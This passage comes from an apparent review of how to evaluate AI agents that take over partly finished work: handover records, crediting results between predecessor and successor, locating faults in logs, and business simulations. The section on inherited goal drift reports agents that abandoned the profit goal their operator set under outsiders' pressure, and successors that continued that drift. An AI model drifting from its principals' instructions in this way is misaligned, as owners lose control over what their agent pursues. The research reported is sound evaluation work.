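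The record had a smaller effect on how many tasks the successors solved. The full log raised the success rate by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points. The two kinds of notes raised it by 1.1 to 10.5 points, and the gain was statistically significant only for Devstral.

### Credit for work that was already finished

In 61 of the 181 handovers, the files already passed the official tests before the successor did anything. An agent that stopped immediately would have scored 33.7%. Another 110 states still needed work, and in the remaining 10 the predecessor had broken an existing feature. Successors that received only the files had these results:

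| Successor | Tasks solved, of 181 | Unfinished work completed, of 110 | Finished work kept intact, of 61 | Broken features repaired, of 10 | Gain over untouched files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 84 (46.4%) | 26 (23.6%) | 54 | 4 | +23 |
| Gemma | 77 (42.5%) | 19 (17.3%) | 58 | 0 | +16 |
| Devstral | 62 (34.3%) | 15 (13.6%) | 47 | 0 | +1 |

Most of each agent's successes were tasks that the predecessor had already solved. Devstral completed 15 unfinished tasks but spoiled 14 finished ones, for a net gain of one. Acceptance bias, the tendency to keep whatever a predecessor left, would have helped in those 14 cases.

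The last column changes a great deal when the same agents also get a record:

| Successor | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +23 | +34 | +32 | +31 |
| Gemma | +16 | +28 | +19 | +18 |
| Devstral | +1 | +28 | +18 | +20 |

Gemma contributes far more than Devstral when both get only the files, but they contribute exactly the same amount when both get the log. An evaluator who tested Gemma with the log and Devstral without it would greatly overstate the difference between them.

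The summary seems to have helped Devstral mainly by showing it when to stop. Devstral solved 17 more tasks with the summary than with the files alone, but 13 of these were already finished tasks that it no longer spoiled. It completed only three more of the unfinished ones.

Notes can also mislead. When KC and Budathoki read individual runs, they found notes that left out a test command the successor needed, and successors that followed the predecessor's diagnosis to a dead end. Gemma completed slightly fewer unfinished tasks with either kind of notes (17 and 18) than without notes (19), though a difference that small could easily be chance.

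### When a stronger model takes over

All three successors in *Handoff Debt* succeeded most often with the full log. But in *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) found that a full history can hinder a strong model that takes over from a weak one. They used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They switched models in both directions and at seven points, the latest being the first model's median run length on tasks of similar difficulty.

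The successor always kept the edited files. It also received the entire conversation, a summary by the predecessor, a summary it had written itself after reading the conversation, or no history at all. To score the results, Ganz and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the two models each handover closed:

quality recovery = 100 × (P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

P is the success rate after the handover, and P_weak and P_strong are the success rates of the weak and strong models working alone on the same tasks. A score of 0 means the handover did no better than the weak model alone, and 100 means it did as well as the strong model alone.

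These are the success rates, in percent, averaged over the seven switch points:

| | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
| Files and full history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Files and predecessor's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
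| Files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The models' solo rates differ between the two directions because each comparison includes only tasks that lasted long enough for a handover. A strong model that continued a weak model's full history recovered 47% of the gap for Claude and 36% for GPT.

The restart control tests whether the owner would have done better to throw away the weak model's work. It discards the files and history at the switch and gives the strong model the original task, but still counts the cost of the weak model's work up to that point. For Claude, continuing solved 69.2% of tasks at $1.61 each, while restarting solved 79.2% at $0.90. Continuing cost more largely because Opus had to process Haiku's long history at every step. For GPT, restarting also solved more tasks (83.7% against 67.5%) but cost more ($0.51 against $0.36), so the choice depends on how much a solved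 task is worth.

Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart results from the strong model's existing solo runs, adding the cost of the weak model's abandoned work, instead of running the restarts separately. This is reasonable because a restarted agent inherits nothing, but it means the restarts necessarily have the same success rate as the strong model's solo runs.

The table also separates the effect of the files from that of the history. Claude's strong model scored 10 points lower when it took over both than when it restarted. It still lost about 7 points when it got only the files, so the history accounts for the other 3. For GPT, the history accounts for about 12 of the 16 points lost and the files for 4. The history's share includes any interaction between the two, because nobody tested a strong model with the history and the original files.

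When a weak model took over from a strong one, removing the history lowered the success rate by 4.7 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT. A likely explanation is that a weak model can follow a strong model's reasoning, while a strong model is misled by a weak model's mistakes. The results of *Handoff Debt* fit this explanation, since Devstral solved the fewest tasks when given only the files and gained the most from the log.

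The two studies may disagree partly because they presented the history differently. KC and Budathoki labelled the log as another agent's work and told successors to check it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz and colleagues presented the history to the successor as its own conversation. But when they added a message telling Claude's strong model that a different model had done the earlier work, its success rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%. A label alone therefore seems to help little, though they did not test an instruction to check the work.

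The penalty for following a weak model may also be specific to coding. In conversations where the user revealed the requirements one at a time, the strong Claude model recovered 86% of the gap after taking over from the weak one. The last requirement always arrived after the handover, so only the strong model saw the whole task. In a web-search test, the strong GPT model recovered 96% of the gap, though restarting would still have been cheaper.

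### Starting from a failed attempt

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) reports an earlier test in which the history hurt performance. Letta, a company that builds agents, had the weak model GPT-4o-mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, kept only the failed runs, and had stronger models take over from there. The stronger models averaged 11.2% from the failed runs, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark.

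This drop overstates the harm caused by the inheritance. Hard tasks are more likely to end in failure, so the second test contains a larger proportion of them. The different mix of tasks could also have contributed to the change in rankings, in which Claude Sonnet 4 fell from first to third and GPT-5 rose to first. *SWE-Residual* avoided this problem by comparing both starting points on the same tasks.

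Letta's comparison of records is more reliable because every version used the same failed runs. Successors did best with only the files, worse with a summary of the predecessor's actions added, and worst with the full history.

### Knowing that something is done

A good record should stop a successor from repeating finished work. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* with HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks. In 300 tasks, the successor has to find the code relevant to a reported problem. In the other 739, which are artificial, it continues a conversation, handles a customer's order or reports on unfinished coding work. Six models took over with either the end of the predecessor's transcript or structured notes written by GPT-4.1. Both records were the same length, so neither had the advantage of containing more text.

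The notes helped all six models find relevant code. On average, the notes preserved 93.0% of the relevant file paths the predecessor had come across, compared with 12.6% for the end of the transcript. On the artificial tasks, the notes raised the average score of five models but lowered Kimi K2's, mainly because it did worse on customer orders.

In most of the order tasks, the predecessor had already changed the customer's address. Successors correctly reported the completed actions in 87.3% of runs with notes, compared with 77.3% with the transcript. But they followed a rule against calling the address tool more than once about equally often, in 95.3% of runs with notes and 95.5% with the transcript.

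This gap is real, but it is weaker evidence about the successors than it seems, because the rule also counts the predecessor's calls. The predecessor had already broken the rule in 90 of the 2,316 runs with each type of record. Those 90 make up most of the roughly 109 failures with notes, so the successors had little room to improve. In 114 runs, both the notes and the transcript clearly showed that the address change was complete. Two successors with notes repeated the change anyway, and none with transcripts did. Changing an address twice does no harm, but an owner would care about even a 2% chance of paying a supplier twice.

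A complete record doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9% of the artificial tasks when it had the full history, and in 85.3% when the researchers gave it the correct current state. Much of the difficulty is therefore in working out the current state from a list of past events.

### Records that are wrong

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, deliberately made records disagree with the facts. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, and stopped an agent just after it had successfully changed some data. They then either kept the change or undid it, and showed the successor a message reporting either success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there in 1,040 runs, with these success rates:

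| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change undone | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change kept | 48.9% | 38.5% |

The successors did better when the message was true. After a false report of failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the work. In tasks where the change had added a database entry, the model added a second one in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The wording may explain some of this difference, because the failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was often less explicit.

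In a second experiment, the predecessor had entered a wrong value in a planning task. Successors got 66% of the remaining entries right when a note identified the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. Pakhomov and colleagues also rewrote the history so that the predecessor appeared to have entered the right value, but left the wrong value in place. This lowered successors' accuracy on the remaining entries from 50% to 44%, even though the history now contained the correct answer.

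By contrast, the results in *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) seem to support deleting failures from the record. In a text simulation of household tasks, adding failed commands to the history of a small model, Qwen3-8B, lowered its success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than adding neutral text of the same length. Deleting a real failed command raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points. But these commands had changed nothing in the simulated house, so the shorter history was still accurate, and deleting a failure is riskier when its effects remain.

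### Goals absorbed from the predecessor

A history can also influence what the successor tries to achieve. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent is told to run a fund for maximum profit, while messages from outsiders urge it to favour companies with low emissions. Most of the newer models tested ignored this pressure for 30 steps when they ran the fund from the start. When they took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had given in, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift away from the profit goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit. All the successors in this test continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so another predecessor might have influenced them differently.

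In a second version, GPT-4o-mini had instructions to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit. Its successors started ten steps after the switch was due. Most recognised that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently sold them all within ten steps.

Menon and colleagues measure drift by what the fund holds. For a fully invested fund, the score is the fraction of its money in the wrong kind of share. Suppose a successor inherits $100m of low-emission shares and puts $10m of new money into profitable ones. Its drift score is 100/110, or 91%, although every purchase it made was correct. The score combines the predecessor's purchases with the successor's failure to sell them.

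The successors inherited the conversation history and the shares together, so the experiment can't show which caused the problem. The history may have changed the agent's goal, or the agent may have been slow to sell shares it already held. A fairer test would give some successors the shares without the history. Unclear instructions were also part of the problem, since GPT-5-mini fully recovered in the first version only when its instructions stated that the budget included existing holdings. In a simulated emergency room, where successors could correct an inherited queue by reordering it, most of the same models recovered completely.

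### What to hold fixed and what to report

An evaluator comparing two successors should save an exact copy of the predecessor's notes and history along with the work, and give both agents that copy in the same form. If each agent writes its own summary of the predecessor's log, the summary is part of that agent's performance, and the resources used to write it should count. If the predecessor or a separate model writes the summary, the evaluator should name the writer and report those resources separately.

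An evaluator needs at least three runs of each successor to find out where a gain or loss came from: one from a clean start, one with only the inherited work, and one with the work and its record. Evaluators who publish results should state whether the successor saw the history as its own conversation or someone else's, and whether it was instructed to check the predecessor's claims. They should also report separate success rates for work that was finished at the handover and work that was not.

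The auditor who checks the inherited work should also check that the record matches it. If the log lists a supplier as paid, the auditor should look at the bank statement. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether to correct any errors in the record. Correcting them gives a fairer test of how well the successor does the job, while leaving them in tests whether the successor checks what it has been told.

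## Can one result be divided between predecessor and successor?

Owners may want a single figure for how much of a success belongs to the predecessor and how much to the successor. The trouble is that each one's effect can depend on the other. Suppose an evaluator tries a weak and a strong agent in both roles on the same projects and gets these success rates:

| | Weak successor | Strong successor |
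|---|---|---|
| Weak predecessor | 20% | 50% |
| Strong predecessor | 40% | 90% |

Replacing both weak agents with strong ones raises the success rate from 20% to 90%. If the evaluator replaces the predecessor first, the rate rises to 40%, so the predecessor gets credit for 20 points and the successor for the other 50. If the evaluator replaces the successor first, the successor gets credit for 30 points and the predecessor for 40.

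The 20 points that move between them are the interaction, 90 − 40 − 50 + 20, which is closely related to the interaction term in Brinson attribution. These points appear only when both agents are strong.

### The Shapley split

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns together. It averages each party's effect over every order in which the parties could join:

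predecessor's share = ½ × [(40 − 20) + (90 − 50)] = 30

successor's share = ½ × [(50 − 20) + (90 − 40)] = 40

Each agent gets the effect it has when the other is weak (20 for the predecessor, 30 for the successor) plus half of the interaction. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole gain.
- A party that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing.
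- Two parties that would make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
- If a result is the sum of two others, such as the sales of two shops, each party's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

The equal-treatment condition splits the interaction in half. Neither agent produces any of those 20 points without the other, so the rule gives each 10. This split is a convention, perhaps a fair one, and not a finding about what caused the success. No further experiment could show that 10 and 10 is right and 5 and 15 is wrong, because the table already contains the result of every combination.

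The successor's 40 is a causal effect in one situation, when half of all projects come from weak predecessors and half from strong ones. Switching to the strong successor then raises the success rate by ½ × 30 + ½ × 50 = 40 points on average. If nine-tenths come from weak predecessors, the average is 32. An evaluator who knows the likely proportions should use them instead of assuming half and half.

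Even the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. The strong predecessor doubles the weak pair's success rate, and the strong successor multiplies it by 2.5. Multiplying these ratios would give the strong pair a success rate of 100%, but its actual rate is 90%. The strong pair therefore does better than expected from the separate effects if the evaluator adds percentage points, and worse if the evaluator multiplies ratios.

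A Shapley share can also mislead an owner who is deciding what to buy. In the *OpenPM* test of trading agents, switching both the builder and the analysts raised the return by 4.5 points, but switching either one alone lowered it. The Shapley rule credits the builder with 2.15 of those points and the analysts with 2.35, yet buying only the builder would have lowered the return by a point.

### Crossing predecessors with successors

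Filling in all four cells of the table requires a crossed design, in which every successor continues from every predecessor's work. Many takeover tests fill in only some of the cells. In HSC-Bench, Li and colleagues gave six successors the same predecessor's histories, so they could compare successors but not measure the effect of changing the predecessor. Ganz and colleagues switched models in both directions, but each direction covers a different set of tasks, so the success rates can't be combined in one table.

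Liu and Qian (2026) ran the full design in *Reach or Solve?*, using each of two versions of the same language model as both predecessor and successor. One version was trained only to imitate demonstrations, and the other had also learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

One test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The predecessor had up to 48 actions to bring the house to a state exactly two correct actions from success. A program checked the distance by trying the possible continuations. If the predecessor reached that state, each successor took over an identical copy of the house and the history, and had two actions to finish. If it never did, the attempt counted as a failure for every successor.

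The other test, TravelPlanner, asks an agent to gather information and write a travel plan. Each successor took over just before the predecessor's final step, with up to four steps of its own. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last two columns apply the Shapley rule to Liu and Qian's figures:

| Test | Imitation only, both roles | Better predecessor | Better successor | Both better | Predecessor's share of gain | Successor's share of gain |
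|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, smallest model | 6.1 | 7.8 | 14.4 | 33.9 | 10.6 | 17.2 |
| Travel, middle model | 12.2 | 22.2 | 24.4 | 48.9 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Travel, largest model | 20.0 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 58.9 | 24.2 | 14.7 |
| Household, familiar rooms | 5.0 | 43.3 | 9.2 | 65.0 | 47.1 | 12.9 |
| Household, new rooms | 5.8 | 48.3 | 12.5 | 79.2 | 54.6 | 18.8 |

The interaction is positive in every row, ranging from 10.6 to 24.2 points, though the 95% interval for the largest travel model starts at just 0.6.

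The household test shows where the interaction between predecessor and successor comes from. In new rooms, the imitation-trained predecessor reached a finishable state in 13.3% of attempts, and the better predecessor did so in 82.5%. Starting from identical copies of the 115 states that either predecessor reached, the imitation-trained successor finished 56.5% and the better successor finished 95.7%. The better successor finished every state that the imitation-trained one did, plus 45 more.

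An attempt succeeds if the predecessor reaches a finishable state and the successor then finishes it, so the two rates multiply:

success rate = arrival rate × completion rate

With the better agent in both roles, the predecessor reaches the handoff in 82.5% of attempts and the successor completes 96.0% of those, so the overall success rate is 82.5% × 96.0% = 79.2%. A better successor can't help with attempts that fail before the handoff, so it raises the overall rate much more when the predecessor usually gets that far.

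Liu and Qian conclude that arrival accounts for the interaction. Their arrival term is 25.9 points, while the term for differences between the states that the two predecessors reached is −1.7. However, the arrival term depends on the successors as well as the predecessors, so it does not justify giving the predecessor all the credit. It is the difference in arrival rates (69.2 points) multiplied by the difference between the successors on the better predecessor's states (37.4 points), and it would be zero if either difference were zero.

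An evaluator could easily get the opposite sign by keeping only the attempts that arrived. Among those, the better successor's advantage was 50.0 points on the 16 states from the weaker, imitation-trained predecessor and 37.4 points on the 99 from the other, so the interaction is −12.6. That figure correctly describes what happened after arrival, although 16 states are very few, but it omits the 104 attempts in which the weaker predecessor left nothing that any successor could finish in two actions.

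The shares also depend on when the handover happens. In new rooms, the predecessor gets about three-quarters of the gain. This is less surprising given that it had up to 48 actions and the successor had two. With an earlier handover, the successor would have had more of the work to do and would probably have received a larger share of the gain.

Testing every pair can take many runs, since ten predecessors and ten successors make 100 pairs. Liu and Qian tested a possible shortcut. They predicted the interaction in new rooms from arrival rates in those rooms and completion rates measured separately in familiar rooms. The predicted interaction was 20.7 points, and the observed one was 24.2. The method is promising but not yet precise, since the 95% interval for the error runs from −7.2 to 14.2 points.

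### Nine models in both roles

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, crossed nine models with each other. One model wrote every reply in a conversation except the last, and another wrote the last. They compared each successor's score with its score when it continued its own conversation, and fitted this model to the differences:

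change in score = overall average + predecessor's influence + successor's sensitivity + remainder

The two effects explained 70% of the variation on a test of answering questions about a text and 74% on a test of following instructions. Most of the variation therefore did not depend on the particular pair, and the rest includes chance as well as interaction.

But sensitivity is not the same as skill. GPT-5-nano had the highest sensitivity on the instruction test, where its success rate rose by 13.1 points when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It probably gained so much because its own earlier replies were poor. Sensitivity also correlated only weakly between the two tests (about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for predecessors' influence), so a successor that copes well with one kind of inherited work may not cope with another.

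The effect of the record can also depend on which model is the successor. In the part of HSC-Bench where successors continue unfinished work, structured notes worked better than the end of the transcript for at least one of the six models on 536 of 739 tasks, but for all six on only 48.

### Learning from agents that move

A company usually can't give the same live project to several agents. Economists have the same problem with wages, since a worker may earn a lot because of their own ability or because their employer pays everyone well. John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, separated the two using records of more than a million French workers. Leaving out adjustments for things like experience, their model is:

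log wage = worker effect + firm effect + error

If nobody ever changed jobs, any pay difference between two firms could come from either the firms or their workers. People who move between the firms make it possible to separate the two effects, because the same person has then worked at both firms. Abowd and colleagues found that differences between workers explained more of the variation in wages than differences between firms did.

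The same model works for agents and projects. Suppose agent X scores 60 on project 1 and 70 on project 2. Project 2 then looks 10 points easier. If agent Y worked only on project 2 and scored 75, the model rates Y 5 points above X and predicts Y would have scored 65 on project 1.

This estimate comes from one agent's move, and luck could easily produce it. Suppose the two projects are equally easy, and luck gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. With one mover, the estimated difference between the projects has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. With 25 movers, it falls to 2.8 points.

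The errors also distort the agents' ratings. If the model estimates that project 2 is 14 points easier than it is, it underrates every agent that has worked only on project 2 by 14 points compared with those that stayed on project 1. When few agents move, the model therefore exaggerates the differences between projects and tends to make good agents look as if they work on hard projects. Economists call this limited mobility bias. The model can't compare two groups of projects at all unless agents that moved between projects link them, either directly or through a chain of other projects.

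Two other problems would remain even with more movers. First, the model has no interaction term. In the example at the start of this section, an evaluator who had seen every pair except the two strong agents would predict 40 + 50 − 20 = 70% for them, but the true figure is 90%. Second, owners often change agents after a bad spell, so some of the later improvement may be regression to the mean. Assigning agents to projects at random would solve only the second problem.

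### Finding the change that introduced a bug

Owners often care about one particular failure, and an average effect can't tell them where it came from. For software, the SZZ method tries to find the change that introduced a given bug. It takes its name from Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Find the commit (a saved set of changes) that fixed the bug.
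2. List the lines that the fix removed or replaced.
3. Look up the earlier commits that put those lines there.
4. Discard any commit made after somebody reported the bug, unless there is evidence that it was a partial fix or that it introduced a different bug.

If the remaining commit dates from before the handover, the successor inherited the bug.

Tracing a bug to the last commit that changed the faulty line can easily put the blame in the wrong place. Suppose the predecessor wrote a line in January that calculates a discount incorrectly, and the successor renamed a variable on that line in March. When somebody replaces the line in June to correct the discount, the history shows the March commit as the last to change it before the fix. An evaluator using a simple version of SZZ would blame the successor for the predecessor's mistake.

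SZZ also can't trace a fix that removes no lines, as *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) explains in a study of the Linux kernel. If a program crashes because nobody wrote a check for an empty file, the fix only adds the check, so there is no old line to look up. SZZ also can't find a commit that caused a bug purely by deleting lines, or trace a bug whose fix is in a different file. These gaps matter especially for coding agents. In *ChainSWE*, the mistakes that spoiled later work usually came from changing too little, and the fix for a missing change may consist entirely of new lines.

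Measuring how often SZZ is wrong requires knowing the true origin of many bugs. Researchers used to check its output by hand, relying on their judgement of unfamiliar code. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) instead tests several versions of SZZ on a hand-filtered set of fixes in which the developers themselves named the commit that introduced the bug. This is a better standard, but it may favour bugs whose origin is easy to recognise, since developers can only name a commit they have found.

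### Where a fault starts and where it shows

An agent's work on a shop or a research task leaves a log, even if it leaves no code to trace. Who&When, a 2025 dataset, tests whether AI can read the log of a failed run and find what went wrong. It has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, labeled with the responsible agent and step.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in which a team had to compare two film rankings. At step 12 an agent retrieved a table. At step 16 another agent used it to find which films were in both top tens, but left out *Demon Slayer*. The wrong answer, five films instead of six, appeared at step 19.

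Correcting either step 16 or step 19 would have produced the right answer. An evaluator who only asks which corrections would save the run therefore can't distinguish the step where an error began from the steps that passed it on. *SIRCA* (2026) raises this problem about earlier methods. Deng and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, which here is step 16.

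Suppose the handover had come just after step 16. Someone looking only at the final answer would blame the successor, but under Deng and colleagues' definition, the predecessor is at fault. The successor could still have checked the table from step 12, which was in the log. The decisive error shows where the failure began, but another agent may have had a good chance to prevent it.

Deng and colleagues' method first uses a language model to map which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and chooses among them. With GLM-5.2, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 52.7%. The best of seven other methods found the exact step in 43.5%, and giving GLM-5.2 the whole log and asking for the answer found it in 17.9%. That last approach came within three steps of the error in 68.5%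 of runs, which is close enough to show a person where to start reading but may put the error on the wrong side of a handover.

A method can score well on some of these tests without reading the log. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of failed customer-service runs. On the two parts of Who&When, the best rule that ignored the log was right only 16% and 12% of the time, so Deng and colleagues' 52.7% reflects real skill, but 17.9% is not much better than such a rule's score.

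The last-step rule does so well because of how researchers label the runs. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures to find the first action after which the correct actions could no longer achieve the customer's goal. Only 66 failures had such an action. In the other 89%, the agent gave up while success was still possible, and researchers put the label at the point where it stopped.

After a takeover, an evaluator could use replays like these to check whether the goal was still reachable. If the predecessor had already made it unreachable, the successor could not have saved the task. If it was still reachable when the successor gave up, the successor could in principle have succeeded, though the predecessor may have made that much harder. The proportion of failures with a point of no return varied from 0% to 87.4% across agents and tasks, so an evaluator has to measure it for the work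 in question.

### Planted faults

Researchers can avoid arguing about labels by planting the errors themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting a fault. These failures seem much easier to diagnose. When asked for the answer directly, GLM-5.2 found the exact step in 69.7% of the runs that Deng and colleagues took from Who&When Pro, compared with 17.9% of Who&When runs.

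Part of the reason may be that planted faults leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*. A simple word-counting program that read each step on its own found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one system, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the planted fault. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without that training lost at most 9 points.

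Planted faults can also change which method looks best. On another dataset, Xu and Gao found that a classifier trained on a language model's internal states located 77.8% of planted errors and 30.9% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The planted errors came mostly from different kinds of task than the natural ones, which may explain some of the gap. An owner diagnosing real takeovers should still give more weight to the results on natural failures.

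Experiments with planted faults show that a mistake in the log may not have caused the failure. In *VERSE* (2026), only 35.7% of the faults inserted into successful runs made them fail. Duplicating a retry loop caused failure 99.2% of the time, while cutting the agent's context short did so 0.4% of the time. An evaluator who finds a predecessor's mistake therefore has to correct it and rerun the work, several times if the agent behaves randomly, to learn whether it caused the failure.

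Missing work is as hard to locate in a log as it is with SZZ. When the planted fault was an agent finishing too early, the diagnosing AI identified the message that followed the fault as the source in all 169 cases. When the fault was a deleted edit, it did so in 75 of 90. If a predecessor's last act before the handover was to delete something important, the same error would place the blame on the successor's first message.

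### When both agents made a mistake

Many failures have more than one source. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81.1% of the runs in TRAIL, another dataset of agent runs, contain more than one labelled error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly lets a run have several failure-inducing steps, each with its own explanation and a better action.

Two faults can combine in different ways. If a predecessor enters the wrong price for an order and the successor skips the check that would have caught it, fixing either mistake is enough to get the price right. If the predecessor instead enters the wrong delivery address and the successor orders the wrong goods, the customer gets the right parcel only if both mistakes are fixed.

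| | Neither fixed | Only predecessor's fixed | Only successor's fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price and skipped check | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Wrong address and wrong goods | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

The Shapley rule gives each agent half the blame in both rows. But the owner could have prevented the pricing error by improving either agent, whereas getting the parcel delivered would have required improving both. Under Deng and colleagues' definition, the parcel failure has no decisive error, because no single correction would have led to delivery. An evaluator who has the results of all four combinations should therefore report them alongside any split.

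## How can an agent running a business or long operation be evaluated?

An agent running a business can't be scored with hidden tests, and there are no published prices from which to work out what the business would have been worth under someone else. Results also arrive late, since stock ordered in March may not sell until June. Researchers therefore mostly test agents in simulated companies, which they can run as many times as their budget allows. Most of these companies start with some cash and no history, so they test how well an agent manages a business but not how well it takes over an existing one.

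### Companies that start from nothing

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models through the 500 days of *CEO-BENCH* three times each and ranked them by the cash left at the end of their best run. Only Claude Fable 5 ($12.6m), GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3m) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4m) finished with more than the $1m they started with. A simple program that keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts capacity to recent use finished with $15.8m.

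Both results in this comparison are best cases. The program's result comes from the best settings found in a grid search. GPT-5.6 Sol's is the best of three runs, whereas an owner would get only one. It went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, so its average is only $3.8m if a bankrupt company counts as zero.

The final cash balance also doesn't show what state the business is in. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers partway through, while Claude Fable 5 still had some in the final week. Anyone taking over from GPT-5.6 Sol on day 501 would inherit $11.3m and no customers. Ending with cash but no customers may be the right strategy in a game that ends on day 500, but few owners want a manager to run their business that way.

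*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller closing value. An agent starts a cross-border online shop with $80,000 and runs it for 30 simulated days, which represent a year of seasons and festivals. Its score is its cash, plus 97% of the money owed by customers or held in escrow, plus 85% of the value of unsold stock, minus its debts. Fifteen models were run ten times each. Their average scores ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51% of all runs lost money.

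Pan and colleagues also wrote their own strategies, which use only information the agents can see. Six of these finished with between $127,000 and $436,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, finished $248,000 behind the strongest and about $61,000 ahead of the weakest, so its contribution over a replacement baseline depends heavily on which strategy the evaluator chooses as the baseline. Pan and colleagues also built the arena, which probably helped them write the strategies.

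Repeating the runs shows how far to trust the ranking. For one run, 0.626 of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between models, and the rest is variation between runs of the same model. For the average of *k* runs, the share is:

reliability = 0.626k / (1 + 0.626(k − 1))

This gives 0.83 for three runs and 0.94 for ten. But all ten runs used the same simulated market, so the figure can't show whether the ranking would hold in a different market.

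Other designers have tried to remove all chance from the market. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), fixed rules decide what customers buy and which offers suppliers accept, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and trades for a year. Chance still affects the outcome because the agent's own choices are partly random. Four of the 18 models tested went bankrupt in some of their five runs but not in others. Fan and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that, because the market's rules are fixed, any difference in outcome comes from the agent's policy and not from chance.

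### Tracing a profit back to an action

A final score doesn't show which decisions produced the profit. *Business Arena* records every movement of money and goods, so it can trace the profit on an order back to the actions behind it. Each trace links the information the agent looked up, what it then did, and the financial result.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash calculated the full cost of delivering a product to Brazil and priced it accordingly, for a margin of 31.5%, but it underestimated the delivery cost of another product and sold it at a margin of −37.0%. Evaluators can also use the chains to compare models. After a sudden rise in tariffs, Gemini 3.5 Flash checked the new rate, stopped selling on the affected route and reopened it on terms that passed the tariff to the buyer. The linked order earned $2,136. MiniMax M2.5 reopened the route without checking the new rate, and its linked order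 lost $34.

This is a good way to find mistakes, but the profit on an order can't be credited to any single action in its chain. Suppose a predecessor bought 100 lamps at $20 each, and the successor sells them at $30 and pays $4 each for shipping. The $600 profit depends on both the predecessor's purchase and the successor's price. If a caretaker routine would have sold the same lamps at $28, the successor's pricing added only $200.

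To measure what a decision was worth, an evaluator has to replace it and run the business again. Pan and colleagues did this with scripted shops, changing one policy at a time in the same ten markets. A shop that set prices from its full costs and adjusted them to sales finished with $144,069 on average. It finished with $93,806 if it always charged a very high markup, and with $35,697 if it priced close to cost. The first pricing policy was therefore worth about $50,000 more than the high markup.

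### Simulations that begin mid-operation

At least two business benchmarks start with a company that already has customers. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), the agent manages the finances of a lending company that starts with $15m in cash and 5,000 borrowers. The simulation runs for 132 months, and a human is one of the baselines. The initial borrowers probably have little effect on the final result after 11 years, so an evaluator interested in the takeover should look at the early months separately. Random events also differ between trials, so one agent may face a better economy than another.

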